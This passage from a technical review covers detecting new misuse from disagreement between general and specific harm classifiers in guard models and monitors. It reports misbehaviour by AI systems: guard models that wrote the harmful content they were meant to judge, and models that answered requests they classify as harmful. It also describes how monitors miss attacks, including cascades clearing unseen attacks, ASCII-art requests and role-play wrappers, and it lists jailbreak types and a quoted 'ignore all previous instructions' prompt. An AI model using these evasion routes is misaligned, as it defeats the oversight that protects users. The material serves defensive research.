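Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the gap is at least 0.5. In the first case, none of the rules raises one, which is correct because two specific classifiers accept the message. The sum of 1.3 is still impossible as a probability. For two categories, the correct formula is

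P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The sum leaves out the last term, so it counts the overlap twice. With calibrated scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the overlap must be between 0.3 and 0.6, and the true total between 0.7 and 1. The maximum is correct only if the overlap is as large as possible, and noisy-or is correct only if the overlap is 0.42.

In the second case, only the maximum raises an alarm. Noisy-or would raise one at a threshold of 0.3, and the sum only at 0.1 or lower. If each specific classifier accepts at 0.5, all ten reject this message, so it is incongruent by definition. The maximum always matches this part of the definition, because the highest score is below 0.5 exactly when all the scores are.

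The alarm may still be false. If the ten categories are scams that never overlap and the scores are well calibrated, the sum correctly gives an 80% chance that the message is one of those scams, even though the scores don't show which one. But 0.08 may just be the score each classifier gives to any unfamiliar text, in which case the sum only adds up noise. A company can check by looking at the scores the same classifiers give to harmless messages.

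Classifiers for overlapping categories often respond to the same feature of a text. Suppose a new kind of misuse has an aggressive tone, and the harassment, hate and threat classifiers each give it 0.3 for that reason alone. If the general score is 0.9, adding the three specific scores leaves no gap, because they also total 0.9. Noisy-or gives 0.66 because it treats one clue as three independent ones. The maximum gives 0.3, leaving a gap of 0.6, which triggers the alarm.

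Long lists also inflate the sum and the noisy-or. With Opir's 996 labels, an average score of 0.001 gives a sum of almost 1 and a noisy-or of about 0.63. With the maximum, each added classifier is another chance for an accidental "accept". If each one independently accepts 1% of new misuse by mistake, a list of 14 hides about 13% of it and a list of 100 about 63%.

The maximum is a sensible default when each category gets its own score from 0 to 1, but it is the wrong choice for a classifier that divides a total of 1 among its categories. Such a classifier might give the letter to the neighbour 0.33 each for harassment, hate and threats. The maximum would be 0.33, and the gap between that and a general score of 0.9 would cause a false alarm. The sum would be 0.99, so the letter would correctly count as a known harm.

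Instead of choosing a fixed rule, a company with enough labelled examples can train a small model to predict from all the specific scores whether a text belongs to at least one known category. The model can learn which categories overlap and which scores are only noise, but its predictions may again be poor on text unlike its training data.

### Forcing parent and child scores to agree

*Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) studies classifiers whose categories form a tree or a directed acyclic graph. Under its hierarchy constraint, anything in a category must also belong to every category above it, so a medical image labeled "stomach" must also be labeled "gastrointestinal system". The classifier must score each parent category at least as high as any of its children.

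Software can enforce the constraint after the classifiers have run by raising the parent's score or lowering the child's. Suppose the general harm classifier gives a text 0.3 and the password classifier gives it 0.8. Raising the parent's score makes both 0.8, so the text counts as a known harm. Lowering the child's score makes both 0.3, so the text counts as harmless. Either way, the general classifier can no longer reject an item that a specific one accepts, which was one of the four combinations in the previous section. Incongruence remains possible because a high general score with low specific scores already satisfies the constraint.

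The correction also removes the evidence that one of the classifiers made a mistake. A company that wants to investigate such errors should store the uncorrected scores.

The guarantee holds only if parent and child use the same threshold. If the general classifier flags requests at 0.5 and the password classifier at 0.3, a request with a corrected score of 0.4 on both is still flagged by the password classifier but not by the general one. The constraint also makes no sense for a classifier that detects a topic, because raising the harm score to match a biology score would label a pupil's question about cell division as harmful.

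Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz build the correction into the neural network, so that it learns under the constraint. A parent category's final score is the highest of its own score and its descendants' scores. This network outperformed earlier methods on 20 standard datasets, but the design could weaken a detector of new misuse.

The network can use its output for a child class to decide whether a point belongs to the parent class. In a small experiment, the points of a narrow class filled one rectangle, and a broader class included that rectangle and a larger one. The network relied on the narrow class's output for every point in the narrow rectangle when the rectangles were apart, for 85% of the points when they partly overlapped, and for none when the narrow rectangle lay inside the larger one.

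A harm classifier with this design could similarly learn to recognise known harms through its specific outputs alone. If every harmful training example had a category, the general output might never learn to respond by itself. A new harm would then get low scores from both the general and specific outputs, leaving no disagreement to detect. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz did not test this, but the risk is a good reason to train the general classifier separately and apply any constraint afterwards.

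Developers can also impose other logical rules. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends the same method to more complex relations between classes. Requiring every harmful text to have at least one known category would make incongruence impossible, although it would make the labels neater.

### How existing systems arrange their labels

GLiGuard has one safe-or-unsafe label, 14 harm types and 11 attack strategies. A request for a password-stealing message inside a story could be labeled both "non-violent crime" and "roleplay bypass". The first label describes the harm and the second describes the technique, so the attack strategies need a separate hierarchy from the harm types.

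The safe-or-unsafe label works as the general classifier for harms but not for techniques. If a prompt is unsafe and matches none of the 11 strategies, the user may have found a new technique or may have made a harmful request openly. To find new techniques, a company would need another general classifier that scores whether a prompt tries to get around the safeguards by any technique. Harmless prompts can also look like attacks. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard flagged one that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions and then asked it to act as an experienced marketer.

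GLiGuard's training labels don't cleanly separate the two hierarchies. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 assigned one strategy to every unsafe prompt, apparently including undisguised requests, so the strategy scores may partly measure harm. GPT-4.1 also assigned only one harm type to each unsafe example, which gave GLiGuard little chance to learn how types overlap, even though it can return several at once.

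GLiGuard also applies a version of the hierarchy constraint. If it predicts any harm type, the final verdict becomes "unsafe", whatever the safety label was. On prompts, this raised the average F1, a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, from 87.0 to 87.7. Letting the strategies override the verdict as well reduced the average to 87.3. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the two overrides together cut F1 from 73.0 to 66.9, largely because of false positives on borderline prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues kept only the override for harm types. A detector that looks for disagreement should use the original safety score, because the final verdict already depends partly on the harm-type predictions.

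IBM's Granite Guardian puts harms and techniques in one hierarchy, with violence and jailbreaking both under its general harm label. If someone used a new jailbreak to request a known harm such as violence, the request would not be incongruent if the violence check flagged it. A company looking for new techniques would therefore have to compare the jailbreak scores separately, as with GLiGuard.

LionGuard 2, the Singapore classifier, provides the most direct measurement of how often general and specific scores disagree. It has a safe-or-unsafe output and six category outputs, all trained together. Some categories have two severity levels, and the score for the severe level can never exceed the score for the mild one. The model has no such constraint between the category scores and the safe-or-unsafe score.

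Tan and colleagues ran LionGuard 2 on 43,075 texts from five benchmarks. In 4.19% of them, about 1,800 texts, the general output was "unsafe" while every category was below its threshold. The reverse happened in 0.70%. The rate of disagreement ranged from 3.2% to 10.0% across benchmarks. It would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where far fewer texts are harmful.

The researchers treated these cases as inconsistencies and did not check whether any were new harms. One of the benchmarks, SORRY-Bench, allows a partial check because it contains only unsafe prompts. About 194 of its 6,090 prompts were incongruent, and the general output was right for all of them. But Tan and colleagues could match many of the benchmark's harms, such as threats and impersonation, to their own six categories, so many of the 194 were probably known harms that the category outputs missed.

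Tan and colleagues note that they could remove the inconsistency by using the highest category score as the general score. They kept the separate output because it improved accuracy, but they plan to reduce the disagreement through joint calibration or training constraints. For a company looking for new misuse, reducing the disagreement could remove useful cases along with the errors.

Mo and colleagues built RouteGuard, which uses a router to identify the kinds of harm a conversation may contain. The router sends the conversation to one or more of five experts, which are small models for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The researchers trained each expert to return an empty set for safe conversations and for harms outside its field. This training should make an expert less likely to assign a new harm to its field merely because it looks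 dangerous.

Specialisation helped in some fields more than others. The agent-safety expert reached an F1 of 94.4, against 80.6 for a single model of the same size that handled every field. The expert on non-violent misconduct did slightly worse than the single model, at 81.5 against 82.6. The average F1 of the largest version of RouteGuard across the harm categories fell from 71.0 to 30.4 on two datasets it was not trained on, so many empty answers on unfamiliar traffic could be misses on known harms.

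OpenAI's biology monitor has a similar structure, but its first stage looks for a topic. According to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent (2025), that stage caught 96% of biology content in tests, and 74% of what it flagged was about biology. The second stage, a reasoning model, uses a threat list that separates weapons work from high-risk and low-risk research with legitimate uses. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of its flags were correct.

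OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an overall safety approach similar to that of earlier models in the series, with added cybersecurity protections. GPT-5.6 still has both stages. For harmless biology homework, this design normally returns "yes" from the first stage and "none" from the second. This is not incongruence, because the first stage never classified the content as harmful.

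### When a cascade discards the disagreement

These systems treat an item very differently when the first or general score is high and every specific one is low.

| System | First or general score | Specific scores | Result when only the first is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | Safe or unsafe | 14 harm types and 11 strategies | Unsafe, unless an override for refusals applies |
| LionGuard 2 | Safe or unsafe | Six categories | Unsafe |
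| Granite Guardian | Harm in general | Particular risks | Depends on which checks the company runs |
| RouteGuard | Which of five fields, if any | Five experts | Safe |
| OpenAI's biology monitor | Biology or not | Parts of the threat list | The response goes through |

RouteGuard's rule is reasonable for reducing false alarms, but it discards the items that an incongruence detector is meant to find. The router has learned to choose a field only when it predicts a harm there. If it sends the pet registry letter to the expert on non-violent misconduct and that expert detects none of the harms it covers, RouteGuard labels the letter "safe".

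In the earlier example of a million messages, the general classifier flags 40 of the 50 new cases and 1,000 harmless messages. In a cascade, the specific stage then clears all 1,040. This looks like a success to the developer, who sees that the specific stage has removed 1,000 false alarms but not that it has also cleared the 40 new cases, because nobody has labelled them.

The company can avoid this by adding a third outcome, "flagged but unexplained", for items that the second stage clears. The response can still go through, but the company saves the conversation for review. In RouteGuard, this would only require recording cases where the router chooses a field and every expert returns an empty set. OpenAI's monitor would also need a general harm classifier, because without one it would list every harmless biology conversation, which would be of little use.

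Even a first stage that does judge harm may flag too much traffic to serve as the general classifier. In the Anthropic cascade that sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage, a million messages would produce about 100,000 flags. If all 50 new cases were among them, a reviewer would find one new case in every 2,000 flags. The company should therefore save the first-stage score as well as the flag and review only the highest-scoring items, or run a more selective general classifier on everything the second stage clears.

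A cascade can also miss new misuse at an early stage. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a cascade that starts with fixed text patterns, continues with a lightweight classifier based on word and character frequencies, and ends with a neural network. If the lightweight classifier is confident that a prompt is safe, the check stops there. When they tested the cascade on attacks from five sources left out of its training, this classifier confidently cleared 72% of them, so the neural network never checked those attacks. The classifier gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so an attack in unfamiliar words can look harmless.

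Recording disagreements cannot recover these attacks, because only one classifier has scored them. A company could send a random sample of the cleared traffic through every stage to estimate how much the first one misses. This can reveal common gaps but will usually miss rare ones. If a pattern occurs 50 times in a million messages, a 1% sample would contain only 0.5 cases on average.

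## Whether general classifiers recognise misuse that is new

Recording disagreements helps only if the general classifier recognises new misuse as harmful. The 2008 experiments hardly tested this. Tests of guard models are more informative, although most use new wordings of familiar harms and very few use harms absent from training.

### General-purpose models and specialised products

An ordinary language model could serve as the general classifier if it is given each message with a short question about whether the message is harmful. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared six such models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with specialised products built only for safety work. Many of these products give a general verdict of safe or unsafe, so a specialised product is not necessarily a specific classifier.

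Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, which are harmless, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. The disguises include encoded text, role-play and wordings that another language model refined until they worked. GPT-4 flagged about 87% of the harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised, and 1.5% of the harmless ones. LLM Guard, a specialised product, flagged 80% of the disguised harmful prompts but almost none of the plain ones. (The main results table seems to have the labels for plain and disguised prompts the wrong way round, because its figures match the results for individual harm categories only if the two are swapped.)

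Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting varied misuse requires the general abilities of a large language model. They called this a "bitter lesson", after the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. But the comparison was tilted towards the general-purpose models, because some of the products, including LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, are made mainly to detect jailbreaks rather than plain harmful requests.

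In a category called "expert advice", the general-purpose models flagged only 3% to 30% of the harmful prompts, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 47%. A model that is asked only whether something is harmful has to use its own standard of harm, which may not cover everything a company's policy forbids. New misuse that falls outside that standard would get a low score from a general classifier.

The BELLS results suggest that a company would miss many cases if it tried to save money by using the main model's refusals as the general verdict. Models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for up to 30% of these requests, and Mistral Large for more than half.

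### Newer results from BELLS-O

A follow-up only partly supports the older claim. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including many newer specialised guards. On plain requests, the best specialised guards did as well as the best general-purpose models. Alibaba's guard Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest detection rate.

The table below gives the share of harmful requests that three of the systems caught, and the average for all 24 systems in this part of the test. Gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 are general-purpose models from OpenAI.

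| Category | Average of 24 systems | Qwen3Guard-8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality | 65.7% | 88.0% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Hate speech | 73.3% | 85.0% | 74.6% | 64.4% |
| Harmful manipulation | 74.4% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| Privacy | 76.1% | 93.0% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| Self-harm | 77.6% | 91.0% | 93.4% | 66.6% |
| Cyber | 85.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 100.0% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
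| Illegal activities | 86.9% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Physical harm | 90.1% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 90.5% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Harm to minors | 90.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| All harmful requests | not given | 94.9% | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| False-positive rate | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Each category has only 100 harmful prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a recent general-purpose model, caught only 74.0% of the harmful requests, although a longer question raised its accuracy by 10 points in a separate run.

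The older claim is better supported for disguised requests. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in jailbreak formats, such as role-plays, and counted how often each system flagged them. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated jailbreak detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, the detector with the highest detection rate, caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. The researchers say their results "refine rather than confirm" the bitter lesson.

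None of the 11 categories is new, so high scores on them don't show that a system would recognise a new harm. The averages do suggest which new harms systems are most likely to miss. Systems did worst on "integrity and quality", which covers requests such as how to take credit for a colleague's work, and best on categories where the danger is obvious. *Poly-Guard* (2025) similarly found that guard models were harder for attackers to fool on severe harms than on mild ones. A general classifier is therefore more likely to notice a new way to injure people than a new way to cheat them out of small sums.

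### Requests that look like ordinary work

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones.

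Young reports smaller falls in accuracy for other models and ranks them by the size of the fall. That ranking is misleading because the two sets have different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that labels nearly everything safe will therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if it detects harm equally well in both.

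The study's totals let us calculate how many harmful prompts each model caught. The ranges in the fifth column of the table below allow for every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

| Model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Harmless prompts cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
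| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

The three strongest guards were much worse at detecting harm on the new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its detection of harm did not get much worse, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young names as the best at generalising, caught about half in both sets and failed to clear a third of the harmless prompts. No model in the table clearly caught more than half of the harmful new prompts.

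Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts in training. That could explain part of the fall, but BELLS-O points to another cause. Its researchers wrote about 300 of their 1,100 harmful prompts themselves, and Qwen3Guard missed only about 56 of the 1,100. Even if every miss was among those 300, it caught at least 81% of them. The difference is that the prompts in BELLS-O are openly harmful, while many of Young's are not. (Waibl and colleagues also counted the answer "controversial" as harmful. Without that rule, Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell to 82.3%, and the two studies may have treated such answers differently.)

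Some of Young's prompts are so mild that a classifier could reasonably label them harmless. One example is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a trainee in computer security might ask. The people who labelled the prompts mostly agreed, but they knew the set was about attacks. A classifier that sees one such question without the rest of the conversation has little information to judge it by. The set is also small, so the margin of error is about 8 points.

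Two of the guards sometimes gave no verdict and instead wrote the harmful content that the prompt requested. Nemotron-Safety-8B, from NVIDIA, did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Software that treats a missing verdict as "safe" will miss these cases. A detector should record them separately, since a prompt that makes the general classifier fail in this way may itself be a new technique.

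### Choosing the general classifier

A company choosing a general classifier should write its own test prompts, keep them out of public datasets, and compare how many harmful prompts each candidate catches and how many harmless ones it flags. It shouldn't rely on public benchmark scores alone or pick the classifier whose score falls least on new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-1B had the highest accuracy on Young's new prompts, but it is a poor choice because it failed to mark 36% of the harmless ones as safe, which would give a reviewer too many false alarms.

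The general classifier can be slower and more expensive than a guard that blocks messages in real time, because a search for new misuse can run offline. In BELLS-O, GPT-5.2 took about one second per plain request and Qwen3Guard took about a fifth of a second. At the prices in the study, a million short requests would cost about $490 with GPT-5.2 and about $4 with Qwen3Guard running in batches. Qwen3Guard is better value for openly harmful requests, but the results on disguised requests make a general-purpose model worth considering for a smaller sample of traffic.

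A general-purpose model's accuracy also depends on the question it is given. Waibl and colleagues tried a one-line question and a long one that listed their 11 categories. Three of the four models they tested, all but Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better with the short question. GPT-5.2, for example, was 93.9% accurate with the short one and 89.8% with the list. Leaving out the list may also help a model find new misuse, because a model that has just read the list may treat anything outside it as allowed. The experiment could not test this, because every harmful prompt came from a listed category.

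Mo and colleagues found that different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe, and that one model has difficulty learning them all. This is a reason to doubt that any single model can do the job well. Their group of expert models also did better than single guard models on unfamiliar datasets, but it can't replace a general classifier, because each expert covers only the harms in its own field. A general classifier that is somewhat worse than the specific ones at known harms is still useful if it catches some of the cases they miss.

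### Harms left out of training

The most direct test of the premise is to train a general classifier without examples of a harm and see whether it still recognises that harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports such a test of a guard model called LEG, using WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with 14 risk categories. The researchers trained one version of LEG on the whole collection and another without certain topics, then tested whether the second version labelled prompts on those topics as unsafe.

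In three of four cases, the general classifier did about as well as the version trained on everything, but for copyright violations its accuracy fell to 62.2%. This is probably because requests to reproduce protected texts read much like other requests for texts, whereas many other harms share words and aims with each other.

This result supports the method because it shows that a classifier can learn something about harm in general. A company without a copyright classifier could still have received a high general score for well over half of those requests. But the test may be easier than real life, because all the prompts come from one collection and harmful prompts on the missing topics may resemble the others in style. The topics were also ones that researchers had already named.

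A harm can be too new to appear in any law or official list. A classifier might still recognise it from alarming words or from its similarity to a listed harm. Without either clue, the classifier has to work out the likely consequences of a request from what it knows about the subject. A small guard model may lack the knowledge or reasoning to do this, even where a larger one succeeds. The larger model may also fail if the relevant research appeared after its training ended. For technical dangers of this kind, a low score from a general classifier is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

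### Jailbreak types left out of training

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment on jailbreak techniques. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. BERT used a single label for all types of jailbreak, so it worked as a general classifier for techniques. When the training and test sets contained the same types, it missed 1.7% of the jailbreaks.

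The researchers then removed one type at a time from training and tested BERT on that type alone.

| Type left out | Typical wording | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 0% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on unrestricted access | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Tells the model to imitate one without restrictions | 4% |
| Character role-play | Gives the model a character to play | 4% |
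| Ethical appeal | Argues that breaking the rules is morally right | 8% |

These figures are low, but three of the five types are similar in that they claim special powers. When the researchers removed "sudo mode", for example, BERT could still learn from the other two. Nothing else in the data closely resembled ethical appeals, and BERT missed them most often. Hawkins and colleagues infer that the more a jailbreak differs from known ones, the harder it is to detect.

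The labels may also have made the test easier. People had labelled only a small part of the collection by type, so the researchers trained other classifiers to label the rest, with an accuracy of just over 80%. These classifiers may have mislabelled some jailbreaks of the missing type, which would then have stayed in the training data.

Less familiar forms of text can defeat nearly every system. BELLS-O includes requests written as ASCII art, in which characters are arranged to form large letters. The median detection rate for these requests was 11.6%, and 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half. The other two also flagged most harmless ASCII art, so they were probably reacting to the form of the text.

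A more capable general classifier would not necessarily help, because ASCII art fooled the general-purpose models too, with a median detection rate of 10.1%.

### How image classifiers handle an unknown bird

The opposite failure occurs when the general classifier recognises a new item but a specific one wrongly assigns it to a known category. Researchers have measured this more carefully for images than for harm detection. In *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that can answer at different levels of a tree of categories. For a bird whose species was not in its training data, the best answer is "bird". Naming a known species would be wrong, and "unknown object" would discard useful information.

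The network divides a probability of 1 among the branches below each branching point. It calculates the probability of a class by multiplying the values along the path from the top. It finds the most probable final class, then checks the path to it from the top down. If the probability of a label on the path is below a threshold, it stops and returns the label just above.

The same procedure could sort the pet registry letter. Suppose that the classifier gives the letter a probability of 0.98 for "harmful" and, within that, 0.95 for "fraud". Within fraud, the most probable scam is "fake shop" at 0.50. The path probabilities are then

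P(harmful) = 0.98

P(fraud) = 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93

P(fake shop) = 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.47

With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier labels the letter "fraud", which is correct because it is a kind of fraud that the tree does not contain.

A classifier that follows the right branch can still make two errors. In over-prediction, it chooses a label that is too specific, which can hide new misuse. If the probability of "fake shop" within fraud had been 0.90, the path probability would have been about 0.84, and the classifier would have labelled the letter as a known scam. In under-prediction, it chooses a label that is too general, such as only "fraud" for an ordinary fake shop, which causes a false alarm in a search for new misuse.

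Chen and colleagues trained their network on photographs from a set of 100 classes, leaving some classes out to serve as unknown ones. At one threshold, it gave the correct answer for 73% of images from unknown classes and 74% of images from known ones. For an unknown class, the correct answer was the closest label above it in the tree, such as "bird" for an unknown finch. If the network had always named a final class, its accuracy on known classes would have been almost 83%, so letting it stop at a broader label lowered that accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

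Most errors on unknown images were over-predictions. On known images, the classifier typically stopped one level too early. A higher threshold would reduce the over-predictions but add more under-predictions, so a company that wanted to miss fewer new harms would have to review more known ones.

These percentages can't be carried over to harm detection. A network that divides probability among known species must assign all of it to them, even when a photograph shows something else, whereas separate specific classifiers can all give low scores. The photographs also came from a curated collection in which unknown classes were common, and no one was trying to fool the network. But a specific harm classifier can make the same kind of error, by mistaking a new case for the known harm it most resembles.

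### When a specific classifier claims the new case

Suppose 50 messages belong to a new misuse pattern. If the general classifier flags 90% of them as harmful, and at least one specific classifier wrongly assigns a quarter of those flagged messages to its own category, about 34 messages would raise an alarm. If the general classifier flagged only a third of the 50, as Qwen3Guard did with Young's harmful prompts, about 12 would.

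This calculation treats the two errors as unrelated, but one probably becomes less likely as the other becomes more likely. When a new harm closely resembles an old one, the general classifier can recognise it more easily, but a specific classifier can also more easily mistake it for the old one. In the jailbreak experiments, among the types missing from its training data, BERT did best on those similar to types it had been trained on. In the image study, unknown classes close to known ones were the hardest to identify as unknown.

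Chen and colleagues measured how well a classifier detects unknown images by the chance that it ranks a random unknown image as more unusual than a random known one. Guessing would score 50%. In their 100-class test, one version of the classifier scored 95% on unknown classes very different from the known ones but only 79% on similar ones. With 1,000 classes, a similar version scored 82% on very different classes and 73% on similar ones. Using disagreement to detect new misuse therefore works best when a new harm is similar enough to old ones for the general classifier to recognise it but different enough for the specific classifiers to reject it.

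The pet registry letter should fall in this range if the three scam classifiers are narrow. A new kind of fake shop would be more likely to get a high score from the fake-shop classifier. The company might then lose little, because the message would still count as harmful and the existing response might suit it.

The loss is greater when a specific classifier reacts to something other than the harm. The dedicated jailbreak detectors in BELLS-O flagged about half of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, apparently because of the wrapper. If a user put a request for a new harm into a familiar role-play, such a detector would flag it for the same reason. A company that counted the request as known misuse would learn nothing about the new harm, which is another reason to keep jailbreak scores separate from harm scores.

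Training can also make specific classifiers less likely to assign unrelated items to their own categories. Chen and colleagues trained their network with a penalty for doing so. For example, when the part of the network that distinguishes dog breeds received a picture of a car, the penalty pushed it to spread its probability evenly among the breeds. A fraud classifier could be trained in the same way on requests for malware or weapons.

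The benefit was small for unknown classes close to known ones. In the 100-class test, their score rose from 76.8% to 79.4%, less than the variation between training runs, and with 1,000 classes it did not improve at all. Just as training on cars may not help a network much to recognise unfamiliar dogs, training on malware may not help a classifier much to recognise unfamiliar frauds. To catch new misuse that a specific classifier has labelled as a known kind, a company could have reviewers check some of the messages that narrowly passed the specific classifier's threshold but got a very high score from the general one.

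## Disagreement between classifiers at the same level

A company can also look for peer disagreement, which is disagreement between two classifiers that do the same task. If only one of two general classifiers scores a message as harmful, one of them is probably wrong, unless their developers define harm differently. This comparison doesn't require a list of harm categories, and it can reveal mistakes by the general classifier, which the search for incongruence relies on.

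### What each kind of disagreement can reveal

The made-up scores below come from two general classifiers, A and B, and a set of specific classifiers. Suppose either kind of alarm requires a gap of at least 0.5.

| Message | A | B | Highest specific score | Gap between A and B | A minus highest specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet registry letter | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Password-stealing message, disguised so that A misses it | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.87 | −0.02 |
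| Ordinary password-stealing message | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| New harm that neither A nor B recognises | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Only incongruence reveals the pet registry letter, because both general classifiers label it harmful and so do not disagree. Disagreement between general classifiers also cannot show that a harm lies outside the known categories, because neither classifier sorts harms into categories.

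If the company compares the specific scores only with A's score, only peer disagreement reveals the disguised message. If it also compares them with B's score, the message becomes incongruent, with a gap of 0.85. A company that runs two general classifiers can therefore make both comparisons, which gives the reviewer a clue about why the message was flagged. A new harm is more likely if A and B both accept the message and every specific classifier rejects it. If only B accepts it, the user may have found a technique that fools A, or B may have raised a false alarm.

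Neither method finds the last message in the table.

### Query by committee

The idea of using disagreement between peer models to decide what a person should look at goes back to *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992). The goal was to train a model with as few labelled examples as possible. The algorithm trains a committee of models on the same data, then selects for labelling the example on which they disagree most.

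One of their two test problems was the high-low game, in which the learner looks for a hidden number by asking whether other numbers are above or below it. Suppose earlier answers have shown that 0.3 is too low and 0.7 is too high. One committee member places the hidden number at 0.4 and another places it at 0.6. Both classify 0.2 as too low, so asking about 0.2 would add no information. They classify 0.5 differently, so asking about 0.5 will show that one of them is wrong.

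Seung and colleagues showed that questions chosen because classifiers disagree on them stay informative even after many rounds, and that the error on new examples falls exponentially with the number of questions. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved the same exponential fall for a two-member committee that picks its questions from a random stream of inputs, provided that the average information from each question stays above a fixed minimum. A stream is closer to the situation of a company that monitors traffic, which can choose which messages its reviewers read but not which ones arrive.

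These results concern simple, well-defined learning problems, and the aim was to locate a boundary efficiently rather than to find anything new. Members of a harm-detection committee would disagree mostly about borderline requests, such as a trainee's question about social engineering. A new harm that every member confidently classified as harmless would never be selected for labeling.

### Training classifiers to disagree

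Classifiers in a committee may agree about an unfamiliar item only because they learned in similar ways. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) addressed this by training classifiers to disagree about new items while still labelling the known ones correctly. Such classifiers can disagree only a little about new items that closely resemble known ones, but much more about items unlike anything in the known data.

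The Detectron test starts with a classifier already in use and a batch of new, unlabelled items. It trains another classifier of the same type to label the known data correctly and to disagree with the original classifier on the new batch. Labelling the known data correctly takes priority. In a batch of n items, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on all n counts for less than labelling one more known item correctly.

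The program then sets aside the items on which the new classifier disagreed and trains another on the rest, up to five new classifiers in all. It measures the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed with the original. To find out how much disagreement is normal, the program repeats the procedure 100 times on unseen items of the known kind. It raises an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those runs.

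Ginsberg and colleagues compared the Detectron with an ordinary ensemble, a group of classifiers not trained to disagree. They tested both on photographs collected separately from the training set, tissue images from different hospitals, and heart-disease records from different countries. The table shows the share of changed batches that each method detected at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Data | Items in batch | Ordinary ensemble | Trained to disagree |
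|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 23% | 37% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 10% | 97% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 13% | 96% |
| Heart-disease records | 10 | 2% | 24% |
| Heart-disease records | 50 | 32% | 82% |

A version that measured the classifiers' combined uncertainty instead of counting disagreements did even better on the heart-disease records, scoring 45% for batches of 10 and 100% for batches of 50.

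The test gives one result for a whole batch, so it would be a poor way to search raw traffic, where a small batch will rarely contain a case of a new misuse pattern. The test also detects changes unrelated to harm. Ginsberg and colleagues report that when they trained a model only on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, the Detectron quickly flagged photographs of other people. A new language or a popular new hobby in a company's traffic could also trigger the test.

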